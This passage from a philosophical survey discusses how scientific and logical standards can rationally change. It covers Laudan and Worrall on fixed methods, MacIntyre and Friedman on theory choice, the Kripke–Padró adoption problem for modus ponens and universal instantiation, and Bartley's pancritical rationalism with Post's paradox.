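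Kuhn later used Copernicus as an example. Astronomers on both sides valued simplicity. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed fewer circles to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. The older system fitted better with the physics of the time. An astronomer could therefore share all of Copernicus's values and still reject his theory. Kuhn's considered view does not make the choice arbitrary, but anyone who hopes to escape the dilemma must still explain what should persuade a person who understands the new reasons but weighs them in the old way.

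### Does something have to stay fixed?

Laudan proposed that scientists can use their aims, methods and theories to correct one another. Many philosophers had assumed instead that scientists settle disputes about facts by appealing to shared methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to shared aims, which leaves no way to settle a dispute about aims. On Laudan's view, facts can show that a method doesn't serve its aim. For example, doctors had a reason to adopt blinding once they learned that patients often feel better because they expect to. Facts can also show that an aim is unachievable, and Karyn Freedman explains that Laudan thought it rational to abandon such an aim. A scientist who wants infallible theories might give up that aim after learning how often well-supported theories have failed.

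Howard Sankey's *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* (1996) describes the dispute that this model started. John Worrall objected that if every principle for evaluating theories can change, we can say only that science has progressed by the standards we happen to hold now. He thought an invariant core of principles was the only alternative to relativism. Abímbólá (2006) sees a similar danger in the philosopher Dudley Shapere's view that everything in science can change.

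Laudan replied that leaving a standard unchanged does nothing to justify it. Even if scientists had always reasoned the same way, a relativist could still ask why that way was any good. Worrall answered that such questions never end, so at some point we must simply assert some basic principles.

Laudan and Worrall may have been closer than they seemed. Laudan treated rules of method as claims about means and ends, such as the claim that people who want risky theories should avoid hypotheses invented only to save a theory. To test these claims, he relied on the inductive principle that if one way of doing things has consistently promoted an aim and its rivals have not, we should expect it to keep doing better. Sankey argues that this principle lets us prefer some methods to others without a permanent set of methods, and he notes that the principle is open to revision. But Laudan said that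 if the principle is unsound, no general rule is sound, which makes it look much like part of Worrall's core. *Is scientific methodology interestingly atemporal?* (1990) concludes from case studies that nothing in scientific method has stayed constant beyond the demands of everyday reasoning, such as not contradicting oneself. If so, the constant core is too small to settle many choices between theories.

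Something has to stay fixed during each change, but it need not be the same thing every time, just as Neurath's sailors can stand on different planks while they replace the rest. But Worrall has a point about the long run. The reasoner who kept reducing λ had a reason for each step, and only someone who compared the last method with a standard outside the series could see that the changes had gone wrong.

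Laudan's principle also requires someone to count the successes. If people use a method to decide whether that method has succeeded, they are in Roxanne's position. The doctors who tested streptomycin avoided this problem because both sides could agree on how many patients had died. Kuhn's chemists also disagreed about which successes mattered most. One chemist could use the principle to find the best way to explain weights, and another could use it to find the best way to explain qualities, but neither could use it to decide which to care about.

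### Explaining why the old standard failed

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a different answer in a 1977 essay and later in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He observed that a tradition of inquiry can fail by its own standards, when its members keep failing to solve problems they consider important. A rival tradition proves better if it solves those problems and also explains why the older one could not. Members of the older tradition must be able to recognise that explanation as good.

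The physics of motion is an example. Aristotle's followers held that a moving body needs something to keep moving it. This seems true of carts, which stop when the horse stops, but the Aristotelians had trouble explaining why an arrow keeps flying after it leaves the bow. In the physics that grew out of Galileo's work, a body keeps moving until something stops it. Friction stops the cart quickly, while the air slows the arrow much less. The new theory explains both the arrow's flight and why the old rule had seemed obviously right. An Aristotelian could check part of this by watching things slide further on smoother surfaces.

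MacIntyre's test avoids much of the dilemma because the Aristotelian can use his own standards to see that his theory has failed and to assess the explanation of its failure, without first accepting every standard of the new physics. A weaker test would be of little use, because anyone can invent an explanation of why other people are wrong. For example, a guru may say that scientists miss the truth because they are spiritually blind. His explanation would fail the test, since it neither addresses a failure that scientists recognise nor explains it in terms they could accept. For the same reason, the test cannot help people who have not noticed any failure, such as Misak's imagined community that judges all outsiders incompetent.

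MacIntyre's test is also less decisive in the case of phlogiston. Defenders of the theory could treat the extra weight of heated metals as a puzzle to solve later, and some suggested that phlogiston made bodies lighter. Lavoisier could explain where the extra weight came from, but not why metals resemble one another. Physicists explained the resemblance in the twentieth century by studying how electrons behave in metals. In hindsight, the oxygen theory was clearly better, but a chemist in the 1780s who cared more about qualities than weights could have applied the test honestly and remained undecided.

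### Reasons available beforehand

In *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), the American philosopher Michael Friedman agreed with Kuhn that scientific revolutions change what scientists regard as a possible answer. A physicist in 1800 who took Euclid's geometry for granted could hardly have understood the claim that gravity is a curvature of space and time, let alone tested it. Friedman argued that philosophical debate can still give scientists reasons to take a new framework seriously while they work in the old one.

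His main example was Einstein. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz had argued that geometry depends on how rigid bodies, such as measuring rods, behave when we move them. Einstein later imagined measuring a spinning disk. According to special relativity, rods laid along the rim contract, but rods laid along a radius do not. More rods therefore fit around the rim, and the measured ratio of circumference to diameter is larger than π. If geometry describes what rods measure, the geometry of the disk is not Euclidean. Einstein also thought that acceleration and gravity have the same effects locally, so he had reason to expect gravity to change geometry. A physicist who knew Helmholtz's work and special relativity could follow this reasoning before accepting general relativity.

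He could also decline the conclusion. Henri Poincaré contributed to the same debate, and Friedman counts his work as part of the bridge to the new standard. Yet Poincaré expected physicists to keep Euclid's geometry because it was simpler, and to explain any odd measurements by forces acting on the rods. Einstein cared about the simplicity of geometry and physics taken together. Both valued simplicity but applied it differently, as Kuhn would have predicted. So Friedman shows how a new standard can become a reasonable option, but not that people ought to adopt it. His answer is also harder to apply when philosophers change their own standards, because they can't rely on another discipline to work out the bridging reasons.

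### Critics who make us ambivalent

Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji doubt that argument alone can begin a deep change of standards. In *The View from Within* (2011), they wrote that "it is impossible to argue normatively against the norms to which one is committed." In their view, checking our views for consistency only puts the ones we already hold in order. They think a deeper change requires a trusted critic whose views differ from ours. We begin to hear the critic's objections as if they were our own, become ambivalent about norms we had taken for granted, and may then form a new view.

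Elijah Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks that criticism from within is underestimated. In his experience, most positions, including his own, fail when criticized on their own terms. He thinks people still cling to them partly because they are poorly trained and partly because they refuse to consider the flaws. He also borrows an example from Nietzsche, in which someone thoroughly trained in intellectual honesty ends up questioning the value of honesty.

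Millgram's main objection is that Fisch and Benbaji show that trusted critics can change our minds, but not that we are right to let them. Someone who accepts a premise that their own standards rule out may simply have made a mistake. Millgram compares this to couples who come to share tastes and opinions. After a breakup, their old preferences often return, which suggests that they had only been accommodating each other. Ambivalence may help with Kuhn's problem, since a chemist who half adopts a rival's priorities can appreciate reasons he had dismissed. But a trusted critic with worse priorities could make him just as ambivalent.

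Millgram tries to repair the proposal with a thought experiment about robot scientists. Each robot searches its beliefs and goals for contradictions and investigates any it finds. When it can find no more, it has reached reflective equilibrium and stops discovering anything. Its designer then copies in some beliefs from robots with fairly similar views, and gives each belief a number between 0 and 1 for how far the robot should treat it as its own. This creates new contradictions for the robot to investigate. If the policy produced better results, Millgram suggests, we would have a reason to adopt it ourselves and, outside a few special fields, to treat reflective equilibrium as a sign that we should take on some views that disturb it. He also remarks that people whose views all fit together are often cranks.

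We could then have good reason to follow a policy of listening to critics, even when we cannot justify a particular borrowed premise. But the designer needs a way to tell which robots are doing better. Millgram suggests counting how many problems they solve, and adds that we must then stop defining a problem by the goals we already have. If the robots design bridges, the designer can see which bridges stand, but robots that do philosophy may disagree about whether they have solved anything, and copying beliefs between them will not show the designer which is right.

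## Can the basic rules of inference be revised?

Worrall thought some principles must stay fixed while scientists revise the rest. The basic rules of deductive logic are the most likely candidates, because people rely on them whenever they examine anything else. In his short 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Lewis Carroll imagined a reasoner who accepts one of these rules but still does not use it.

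Achilles offers the Tortoise two premises: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both, but not the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles therefore asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it but still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding premises of this kind, but the same thing will happen each time. The missing step is modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from "if P, then Q" and P. The Tortoise has accepted the rule only as another sentence, which is different from using it to make an inference.

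Quine used this regress in 1936 against the idea, usually associated with Carnap, that logic is true by convention. On this view, people decide to count the laws of logic as true whatever they observe, which would explain why the laws seem necessary and why nobody needs an experiment to know them. But there are infinitely many logical truths, so people would have to adopt general conventions, such as "every sentence of the form 'if P, then P' is true". To conclude from this that "if it is sunny, then it is sunny" is true, they would have to infer that the convention covers this sentence. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021), in *How to Adopt a Logic*, quote Quine's conclusion that "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions". Quine also considered whether people might adopt conventions through their behaviour and write them down later. But he thought such conventions would be hard to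 distinguish from firm beliefs, so calling them conventions would explain nothing.

In 1951 Quine argued that logical laws are beliefs like any others and that no belief is immune to revision. His example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that for any statement, either it or its negation is true. In 1969 Putnam proposed a different change for similar reasons. Ordinarily, "P, and either Q or R" is equivalent to "either P and Q, or P and R", but Putnam suggested that this fails for some statements about quantum particles. In lectures in 1974, Saul Kripke replied that Carroll's regress damages Quine's own view as much as Carnap's.

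### The adoption problem

Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, developed Kripke's argument in a 2015 dissertation and named it the adoption problem. She argued that people cannot adopt certain basic rules unless they already infer by them, in which case they have no need to. By "adopt", Padró means accepting a rule one has never followed and, because of that acceptance, beginning to infer in accordance with it. Someone who began making the right inferences because of a knock on the head would not have adopted the rule.

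Kripke's main example is universal instantiation, the rule that takes us from a general statement to a particular case. Padró calls the reasoner Harry. He believes that all ravens are black and knows that there is a raven in a dark room, but he does not infer that it is black. A friend tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes her. To use what she has told him, he would have to reason like this:

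1. Every universal statement implies each of its instances.
2. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement.
3. So "all ravens are black" implies each of its instances.
4. "This raven is black" is one of its instances.
5. So "all ravens are black" implies "this raven is black".

Harry must apply a claim about all universal statements to one of them to reach line 3, then apply a claim about all instances of that statement to one of them to reach line 5. Both steps are universal instantiation, so he would have to use the rule twice just to learn that it covers this raven. Telling him more facts about grammar will not help. Fiore (2022) points out in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show* that Harry would still be stuck even if he knew which statements are universal and which are their instances.

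Fiore works through modus ponens in the same way. Suppose that Harry now applies general statements normally but has never used modus ponens. He believes that it is night, and that if it is night, it is dark. He also accepts the rule that for any P and Q, if you accept P and "if P, then Q", you should accept Q. He can apply this rule to his own case and get "if you accept 'it is night' and 'if it is night, it is dark', accept 'it is dark'". He knows that he accepts both, but he would need modus ponens to act on this conditional instruction.

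### What the argument threatens

People can infer by a rule without believing it, and vice versa. *Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts, 2023) observes that people drew conclusions about particular cases from general beliefs long before Greek logicians stated the principle. Harry, an imagined person who comes to believe the principle, still draws no such conclusions. His case is awkward for Quine, who treated logical laws as further beliefs that we accept for their consequences. Kripke objected that Harry's new belief would not lead him to a single prediction. A physicist who accepts a new geometry can use logic to work out its consequences, but someone who accepts a new logic must already have some logic to do the same. Kripke concluded that logic "cannot be just like geometry".

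Boghossian and Wright (2023), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, distinguish Quine's claim that logical laws are justified by helping science succeed from his claim that scientists could rationally revise any of them in response to observations. Kripke's argument does not clearly affect the claim about justification, since Quine could say that evolution or upbringing gave us our rules and that their success has since confirmed them. But people who revise a rule rationally usually write down a better one and let it guide their reasoning, and someone who lacks a basic rule of inference cannot adopt it that way.

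### Rules that govern themselves

Finn's *The Adoption Problem and Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic* explains well why universal instantiation and modus ponens cause trouble. Every rule of inference is general, because it covers all cases of some kind, and conditional, because it states what we may do if such a case arises. Universal instantiation is a general rule for handling general statements, and modus ponens is a conditional rule for handling conditionals, so each governs its own use. Finn argues that the problem arises whether the rules are conventions or scientific hypotheses, so Carnap, who thought people were free to choose whichever logic they found useful, faces it as much as Quine does.

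Finn adds that nobody can adopt any other rule either, because applying any rule takes both modus ponens and universal instantiation. This is true of Harry, but most people can already use both. Cohnitz and Nicolai imagine someone who has never used the rule that if a particular thing has a property, then something has that property. We tell her the rule and show her a white sheet of paper. She applies the rule to the paper, then uses modus ponens to conclude that something is white. She has now adopted the rule in Padró's sense.

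Cohnitz and Nicolai think she needs even less than universal instantiation. She only needs to be able to put particular sentences into a general pattern, and anyone who speaks a language can do something like this. A person who understands "Sam kisses Martin" can also understand "Martin kisses Sam", because they can rearrange the parts of a sentence.

They also observe that most of the revisions logicians have debated involve dropping a rule. Intuitionists, who hold that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it, give up the law of excluded middle. Paraconsistent logicians weaken the rules for negation so that a contradiction no longer implies every statement. Both changes remove inferences without adding new ones. The ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" leaves little to add, because any general law it does not already contain would make every sentence provable.

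An intuitionist who converts to classical logic has to add something, such as the rule that takes us from "not not P" to P. Because she already uses modus ponens, she can put the sentence she is considering into the pattern "if not not P, then P" and draw the conclusion. Some paraconsistent logics restrict modus ponens, and Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that a person can usually apply the restricted version by using that version itself. They admit that someone who lacked modus ponens entirely could not adopt it, but they doubt that such a creature could reason at all.

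This answers Kripke in the case of working logicians. But Quine's claim was about every logical law, and Cohnitz and Nicolai defend it only by assuming that the reasoner starts with some basic skills and keeps them.

### A looser notion of adoption

Fiore agrees that people can adopt many rules, and gives cases in which theory also overrules intuition. A student called Carrie can use modus ponens and universal instantiation. Her teacher tells her that she may infer anything from a statement and its negation, and asks her to suppose that the president is both good and not good. She infers that 0 = 1. The rule may still strike her as absurd, but she follows it on her teacher's authority. Later a philosophy teacher persuades her of Putnam's view. She accepts that 2 is prime and that it is either even or odd, but she no longer treats it as a matter of logic that 2 is either an even prime or an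 odd one. Carrie's case suggests that Kripke's claim that we can only reason "as we always did" is too strong.

Fiore also thinks that Padró's definition is too demanding for the question of whether people can revise their logic, because it requires that the person has never inferred in accordance with the rule. Suppose Barry applies a general statement to particular cases only when it is about statements. From "all contradictions are false" he will infer that a given contradiction is false, but from "all ravens are black" he infers nothing about any raven. If he then accepts universal instantiation, he can apply it to "all ravens are black", since the rule is about statements, and reach the conclusion about the raven that Harry could not reach. Fiore calls this weak adoption. Barry can acquire modus ponens in a similar way if he already infers Q from P and "P entails Q". He only has to accept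 that P and "if P, then Q" together entail Q.

Barry's success does not help Harry, because Barry was already using a rule closely related to the one he adopted. It is still a real case of bootstrapping, because he reasoned with a rule he trusted in a narrow area to justify using it much more widely. Padró's definition leaves out this kind of improvement, which is probably more common than learning a rule from nothing.

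### Learning to infer

Devitt and Roberts think the problem looks insoluble because philosophers expect too much of belief. They argue that inferring is a skill, and that nobody acquires a skill just by accepting a description of it. A high jumper learning the Fosbury Flop, a backwards jump over the bar, may start from written instructions. She follows them many times, until the movement becomes automatic, and may then forget them.

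Devitt and Roberts concede that Harry cannot train himself. If he used the same method and repeated the instruction "infer an instance from a general statement you believe", he would draw pointless conclusions about random objects. He also needs to know when to infer, which takes a more complicated instruction, such as "if I want to know about some object, and I believe that it is an F and that all Fs are G, infer that it is G". To follow this, he would have to apply a general instruction to a particular case and act on a conditional, which are the very skills he lacks.

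Harry could hire a coach, though. Suppose he believes that all the animals in a certain film talk and that Alex is an animal in the film. When he wonders about Alex, the coach says, "Infer that Alex talks." After many such examples, Harry begins to draw these conclusions unprompted. Devitt and Roberts consider this change rational because Harry hired the coach after accepting the principle and deciding to follow it.

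Padró had ruled out training because, in her view, Harry's acceptance of the principle must be his only reason for inferring as he does and must fully explain why he does so. Devitt and Roberts answer that by this standard nobody could learn any skill from instructions. They are right that the standard is very strict, but Padró has a reason for it. Harry cannot apply the principle to particular cases, so if a bad coach trained him in a fallacy, he could not detect it by comparing the lessons with the principle he accepted. He would need an external check, such as watching the film to see whether Alex talks.

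### A different adoption problem

Boghossian and Wright doubt the original argument for other reasons. The argument assumes that Harry must have the habit of instantiating before he hears the rule, but he might acquire the habit and begin to apply the rule at the same moment. It also assumes that a rule can guide people only if they infer from it what to do. If that were true of rules of inference, every inference would require an earlier one, and nobody could complete an inference. A tennis player who has decided to approach the net after first serves and stay back after second serves does not deduce what to do during each point, and perhaps Harry could follow universal instantiation just as directly.

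They think a different problem remains, which concerns what Harry means by "all". He can use the word in a limited way, such as looking at a tray of biscuits and reporting that all of them are chocolate. But nothing in his understanding of the word commits him to conclusions about an unseen raven. Any statement of universal instantiation must use "all" or an equivalent, and because he will understand it in his limited sense, he won't learn from it how to treat instances. If his understanding of "all" did support the inference and he had simply never noticed, he would not be adopting a new rule. He would be like someone who realises for the first time that if town A is downstream of town B, and B is downstream of town C, then A is downstream of C.

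The argument applies to any logical word that nobody can explain without using it or an equivalent. It also bears on Quine's claim about justification, which the original problem mostly didn't address. Harry cannot test the rule by checking whether using it improves his predictions, because he will not apply it in the way that would produce new ones. If he has any reason to accept the rule, at least part of that reason must come from what he already means by "all".

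Devitt and Roberts question whether understanding "all" requires a person to instantiate. *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* (Lixandru, 2025) takes a view closer to Boghossian and Wright's, accepting that people like Harry lack a concept needed to understand the rule. But it argues that they can acquire the concept by immersion in a suitable activity. This seems compatible with Boghossian and Wright's view, since they deny only that stating the rule could guide Harry to the new practice. A coach might succeed by changing what Harry means by "all".

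### Could experience count against modus ponens?

None of this directly prevents people from dropping a rule they already use. Boghossian and Wright have a separate argument that nobody could rationally drop modus ponens or universal instantiation altogether. Suppose Harry, who uses both rules, is working on a scientific theory that keeps failing. He comes to believe that if he stops using them, he will avoid the failures. To act on this belief, he has to apply a general policy to his own case and draw the consequence, so he would be using the rules in order to give them up.

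A reasoner could revise a basic rule of inference by restricting it. In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee offered a possible counterexample to modus ponens from the American election of 1980. Polls put Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. But they did not have good reason to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to. Someone persuaded by this example might allow modus ponens only when the conclusion is not itself a conditional. Boghossian and Wright reply that a restricted rule still applies to every case that meets its conditions, and that following it requires some unrestricted form of instantiation and of reasoning from conditionals.

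Their other argument is about blaming a rule for a failed prediction. To do this, a scientist must first show that the prediction follows from the theory together with the rule. If she uses the rule to show this, then doubting it removes her reason for thinking there was a problem. For most rules, she can avoid this by rewriting the rule as a premise, which she can then doubt while reasoning with modus ponens and substitution alone. This does not work for modus ponens, because she would still need it to draw any conclusion from the premise.

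The philosopher Joshua Schechter objected that reasoning with a rule might still show that the rule is unsound. Suppose a witness testifies that he is unreliable. If he is reliable, his testimony is true, so he is unreliable either way. Boghossian and Wright answer that a failed prediction could always be due to something other than the rule, such as the theory or the instruments. If the rule is sound, something else is at fault, so the failure does not show that the rule is unsound. This reply is good for experiments but weaker for logical paradoxes, which depend on far fewer assumptions. But Boghossian and Wright accept that paradoxes can give people a reason to revise logic, and deny only that the reason would be empirical.

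Devitt and Roberts suggest a way to make such changes safer. If a reasoner judges a new rule better whether she uses the old rule or the new one, her decision does not depend on which one she trusts. This removes the incoherence but does not guarantee an improvement. Lewis's reasoner, who kept lowering λ, would have passed this test at every step, because each method she switched to also rated itself above the one she had left.

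An anonymous referee suggested to Boghossian and Wright that Neurath's crew might, over many repairs, replace every plank, including modus ponens. Boghossian and Wright reply that some form of instantiation and some form of reasoning from conditionals must survive any number of revisions, though those forms can change. W. W. Bartley, a student of Karl Popper, gave logic a special place in criticism for a related reason.

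### What people can change, and how

A reasoner who keeps some version of both rules can therefore drop excluded middle, Putnam's equivalence or the usual rules for negation, and still explain why. She can also adopt many new rules by accepting them. Someone with no version of either rule would have to get them from training, upbringing or evolution, as our ancestors presumably did.

Philosophers still disagree about whether such training could count as a rational change of logic. *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (2025), a survey of the debate, presents the problem as four claims about inference that cannot all be true, and classifies replies by which claim they reject. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, Birman (2023) uses the problem to question more broadly whether basic logical principles could play a fundamental role in how anyone infers. If they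 do not, defending or criticising a principle may explain little about why people reason as they do.

Others use the problem to settle disputes within logic. Rubin (2025), in *Indicative Conditionals and the Adoption Problem*, starts from the claim that nobody can adopt modus ponens and argues that a correct logic of ordinary "if" sentences must include it. That step needs a further premise, because people might do better to restrict a rule even if they could not have adopted it from scratch, as McGee's example suggests. Boghossian and Wright are more cautious, saying that their argument about blame does not explain how we know, if we do, that modus ponens and universal instantiation are sound.

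## Can the commitment to criticism itself be criticised?

Someone who gives up a rule of logic because of an argument still trusts arguments. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper asked what that trust rests on. He considered the principle that people should accept only what argument or experience can support. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford had held a similar view, writing that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Popper pointed out that argument and experience cannot support the principle itself, because they persuade only people who have already decided to take them seriously. Anyone who followed the principle would therefore have to discard it.

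Popper concluded that rationalists start from "an irrational faith in reason", which he wanted to keep as small as possible. He regarded adopting this faith as a moral choice, because he feared that people who despise argument will settle their disputes by force. Cíntora (2004), in *Miller's Defence of Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, objects that anyone who weighs the consequences of a choice already relies on argument. Popper could accept this, since he thought such reasoning may inform the decision but cannot settle it.

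His admission also gave dogmatists an easy retort, which philosophers call the *tu quoque* ("you too"). If even a rationalist has to begin with a commitment he can't defend, he has no right to criticise a religious believer or a nationalist for beginning with a different one. Popper's student W. W. Bartley tried to answer this retort in *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962).

### Bartley's answer

Bartley thought Popper had not fully given up the idea that a rational position must be justified. Popper called faith in reason irrational because nobody could justify it. But he also held that nobody can justify a scientific theory, and that scientists are rational anyway if they test their theories and drop the ones that fail. Bartley applied the same standard to rationalism. On his view, a rational person justifies nothing and holds every position open to criticism, including her most basic standards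 and this policy. She may have strong convictions, but she is "committed, attached, addicted, to no position". He called this pancritical rationalism.

According to Agassi (2012), in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified*, Popper made two concessions to the irrationalist when he needed only one. He lowered the standard of rationality from proof to criticism, and he also admitted to a faith. The first concession made the second unnecessary, because a person can hold the critical attitude while leaving it open to criticism. Agassi thinks Bartley proved this, but considers Bartley's own theory open to dispute.

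The change also gives rationalists a different question to answer. In *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007), David Miller, another defender of Popper's philosophy, replaces "Why should we be rational?" with "What is objectionable about adopting a rational attitude?" Nobody can answer the first question without assuming that reasons matter, but a rationalist can answer the second, perhaps by saying "nothing so far". This also answers the *tu quoque*, because although the believer can still refuse to listen to criticism, he can no longer excuse himself by saying that the rationalist does the same.

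Bartley listed four ways to criticise a position. We can ask whether it is consistent, whether it conflicts with observation, whether it conflicts with established scientific theories, and whether it solves the problem it was meant to solve. The last question is important in philosophy, where observations seldom refute anything. The positivists, for example, wanted their verification criterion to separate factual claims from nonsense, and Church showed that Ayer's version could not do it.

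All four checks depend on logic. A critic derives a consequence from a position, finds that the consequence is false, and infers that something in the position is false too. Someone who rejected that inference could accept that the consequence follows and is false, and still see no reason to change her mind. Bartley therefore called a minimal logic an "absolute presupposition" of critical argument. People can abandon it, but only by abandoning argument too, so they can't claim that an argument led them to do so.

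In *William Bartley's pancritical rationalism*, Alamuti objects that Bartley's theory does not explain how a rationalist would use logic to refute his own claim to be rational. Miller answers that a critic may use a rule of inference to refute the same rule. Using a rule to argue for itself is circular, because the arguer assumes what he wants to establish, but using it to argue against itself is not. Suppose that, using only the rule, we can derive a case where it leads from truth to falsehood. If the rule is valid, the derivation is sound and shows that the rule is invalid, so the rule cannot be valid. Similarly, in Schechter's example, a witness loses our trust by testifying that he is unreliable. Miller adds that physicists use physics to refute physical theories, and nobody concludes from this that physics is invincible.

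He is right that a critic may use the rule she attacks. But most derivations rely on several rules, so she has to decide which one to reject. She also needs some logic to get from "if the rule is valid, it is invalid" to "the rule is invalid". She can therefore criticise any particular rule, but probably not all of them at once. This leaves Bartley's minimal logic mostly intact, but makes it harder to say which rules that logic includes.

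### Post's paradox

The philosopher John Post argued that Bartley's policy defeats itself. Bartley gave a simplified version of the argument, which needs only two statements:

A. All positions are open to criticism.

B. A is open to criticism.

Directly criticising A, the claim that every position can be criticised, leads to no contradiction. A critic might find a position that nobody could criticise. This would show that A is false. It would also show that B, the claim that A can be criticised, is true, since she would have criticised A successfully.

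Suppose she tries to criticise B by showing that it is false. Since A implies B, A must be false as well. But B is the claim that A is open to criticism, and showing that A is false is a way of criticising it. Any refutation of B would therefore prove B, so nobody can refute it. If a rational person holds B, she holds a position that is not open to criticism, and A is false.

She could avoid this by excluding B from the positions her theory covers, but then the theory no longer covers everything. Post concluded that any theory of rationality of this general kind, including Popper's, is either inconsistent or incomplete. He called this a Gödelian theorem, after Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

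Bartley suggested that logicians might block the paradox with one of their usual restrictions on statements that refer to themselves. Cíntora finds this too vague. It would also be an odd remedy for Bartley, whose position was supposed to improve on Popper's by applying to itself.

*The retreat to commitment* (Jlsperanza, 2015), a mailing-list post with extracts from the second edition of Bartley's book, gives several other replies. Bartley observed that Post relies on two premises: every criticism of B is also a criticism of A, and no criticism of A is a criticism of B. Together they imply that nobody can criticise B, whatever the content of A and B, so Bartley called them a recipe for paradox. This reply is weak because Post has a reason for each premise. Bartley also complained that Post had reversed his view. Bartley had said that people may rationally hold a position if it is open to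 criticism and survives it, but Post took him to mean that they may rationally hold *only* such positions. Post restated his argument to meet this complaint, though, and Bartley's own description of the rationalist, who holds *all* her positions open, seems to support Post's reading.

Bartley's better reply was that Post treats "open to criticism" as if it meant "possibly false". The claim that 37 × 43 = 1,591 could not have been false, but a person can still hold it open to criticism by checking her working whenever somebody objects. Kelly (2011), in *A Pancritical Paradox?*, similarly argues that logic can be both unrevisable and criticisable. If this is right, B can be open to criticism even if nobody can refute it, and the paradox fails at its last step.

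The philosopher Miloš Taliga made a related point in 2022. Bartley's version of the paradox assumes that a critic makes B false by arguing that it is false. But people often argue badly, and an unsuccessful argument against B is still a criticism of it. Cíntora's *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* (2024) accepts this point, although Cíntora had earlier thought that the paradox was a good reason to return to Popper's view.

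These replies succeed by weakening the policy. If being open to criticism required that a position could turn out to be wrong, the policy would be a claim about every position. On the weaker reading, it mainly describes how a person treats her positions. Bartley was content with this because he thought rationality is a property of people and of how they hold their views, not of the views themselves.

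### Miller's defence

Miller tried to solve the paradox without weakening what "open to criticism" means. He distinguished the positions a rationalist adopts from the statements that follow from them. Every position must be open to criticism, but the statements that follow from it need not be. Scientists already accept statements like this. "Halley's comet will return in 2061" implies "Halley's comet will return some day". Astronomers could refute the first by watching the sky that year, but no amount of waiting would refute the second. A person who believes the second only because of the first is not being dogmatic, since she will lose her reason for it if the comet fails to appear in 2061. Miller says B follows from A in the same way, so the rationalist never has to adopt B separately.

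Cíntora replies that Miller gives no general way to tell positions from mere statements, which makes the distinction look like a device for avoiding the paradox. B also seems too central to the theory to count as a by-product. If rationalists may shield some core assumptions from criticism, the irrationalist can again reply "you too".

The distinction is vague, but the new retort is not very strong. A rationalist never has to take B on faith, because B follows from A as long as she accepts A, and any refutation of A would prove B. Religious doctrines usually lack this feature. Bartley also noted that B has too little content to justify any other claim, so even someone who treated it as dogma could do almost nothing with it.

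### Can any criticism hurt it?

John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's in London, raised a different objection in 1969. He argued that Bartley's position was safe from refutation because its defenders could count any criticism of it as confirmation that it is open to criticism. Defenders of some belief systems do treat every objection as support, and it would be embarrassing if a theory about being critical allowed the same.

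But being open to criticism is different from surviving it. Suppose an engineer says that her bridge is safe and that anyone may test it. If it collapses under a heavy lorry, she was right that people could test it but wrong that it was safe. In the same way, a strong objection to Bartley's policy would confirm that the policy was open to criticism and also give people a reason to abandon it. Watkins seems to have changed his mind and accepted that the policy could fail. In 1971, after reading an unpublished paper by Post, he published what he called a refutation.

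Bartley's policy could also be criticised without paradoxes. A friend of Peirce's begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its bad arguments deceived him, and this worry suggests a possible objection. If psychologists found that people who keep every belief open to debate are more often talked out of true beliefs than false ones, the policy would fail Bartley's fourth check, at least for people who want true beliefs. A pancritical rationalist would have to take that evidence seriously, and might decide to stop debating certain subjects with skilled persuaders.

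Bartley accepted that a pancritical rationalist could give up her policy of holding everything open to criticism, and compared this to a democracy voting to abolish itself. Hauptli (1991), in *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, thinks the comparison exposes a flaw. A pancritical rationalist must accept every criticism tentatively and be ready to reconsider it. But if a criticism persuades her to abandon the policy, she is no longer committed to reconsidering anything, including that criticism. If she refuses to abandon the policy, she has shown that she was committed to it all along.

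This does not make the policy incoherent. She can accept the criticism tentatively at first, and someone who has left rationalism may still think again. But Hauptli has found an important asymmetry. After most changes of mind, a person keeps the habits that would help her discover that the change was a mistake, whereas if she gives up rationalism she may lose them. A bad criticism could then leave her stuck in her error, so she has good reason to demand more before accepting a criticism of this kind. Bartley's policy permits such caution but provides no way to tell when it becomes dogmatism.

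### Which criticisms should succeed?

Bartley removes the need for a fixed starting commitment, but a person still has to start somewhere. Someone who has never listened to an argument will not start listening because Bartley recommends it. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, Miller (2007) calls adopting reason a free act that a person can cancel at any time, and Agassi suggests treating rationalism as a working hypothesis. Both descriptions seem more accurate than Popper's "faith", because a person can try out an assumption without promising to keep it.

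Cíntora doubts that the difference matters much, because the rationalist still can't justify or criticise the value of argument without arguing. He says the choice between Popper and Bartley may be a matter of taste, since one calls this assumption a dogma and the other a presupposition. But if Miller is right that a rule can be used against itself, arguments can at least count against relying on argument. The imagined evidence about skilled persuaders does so, and a dogmatist would ignore it.

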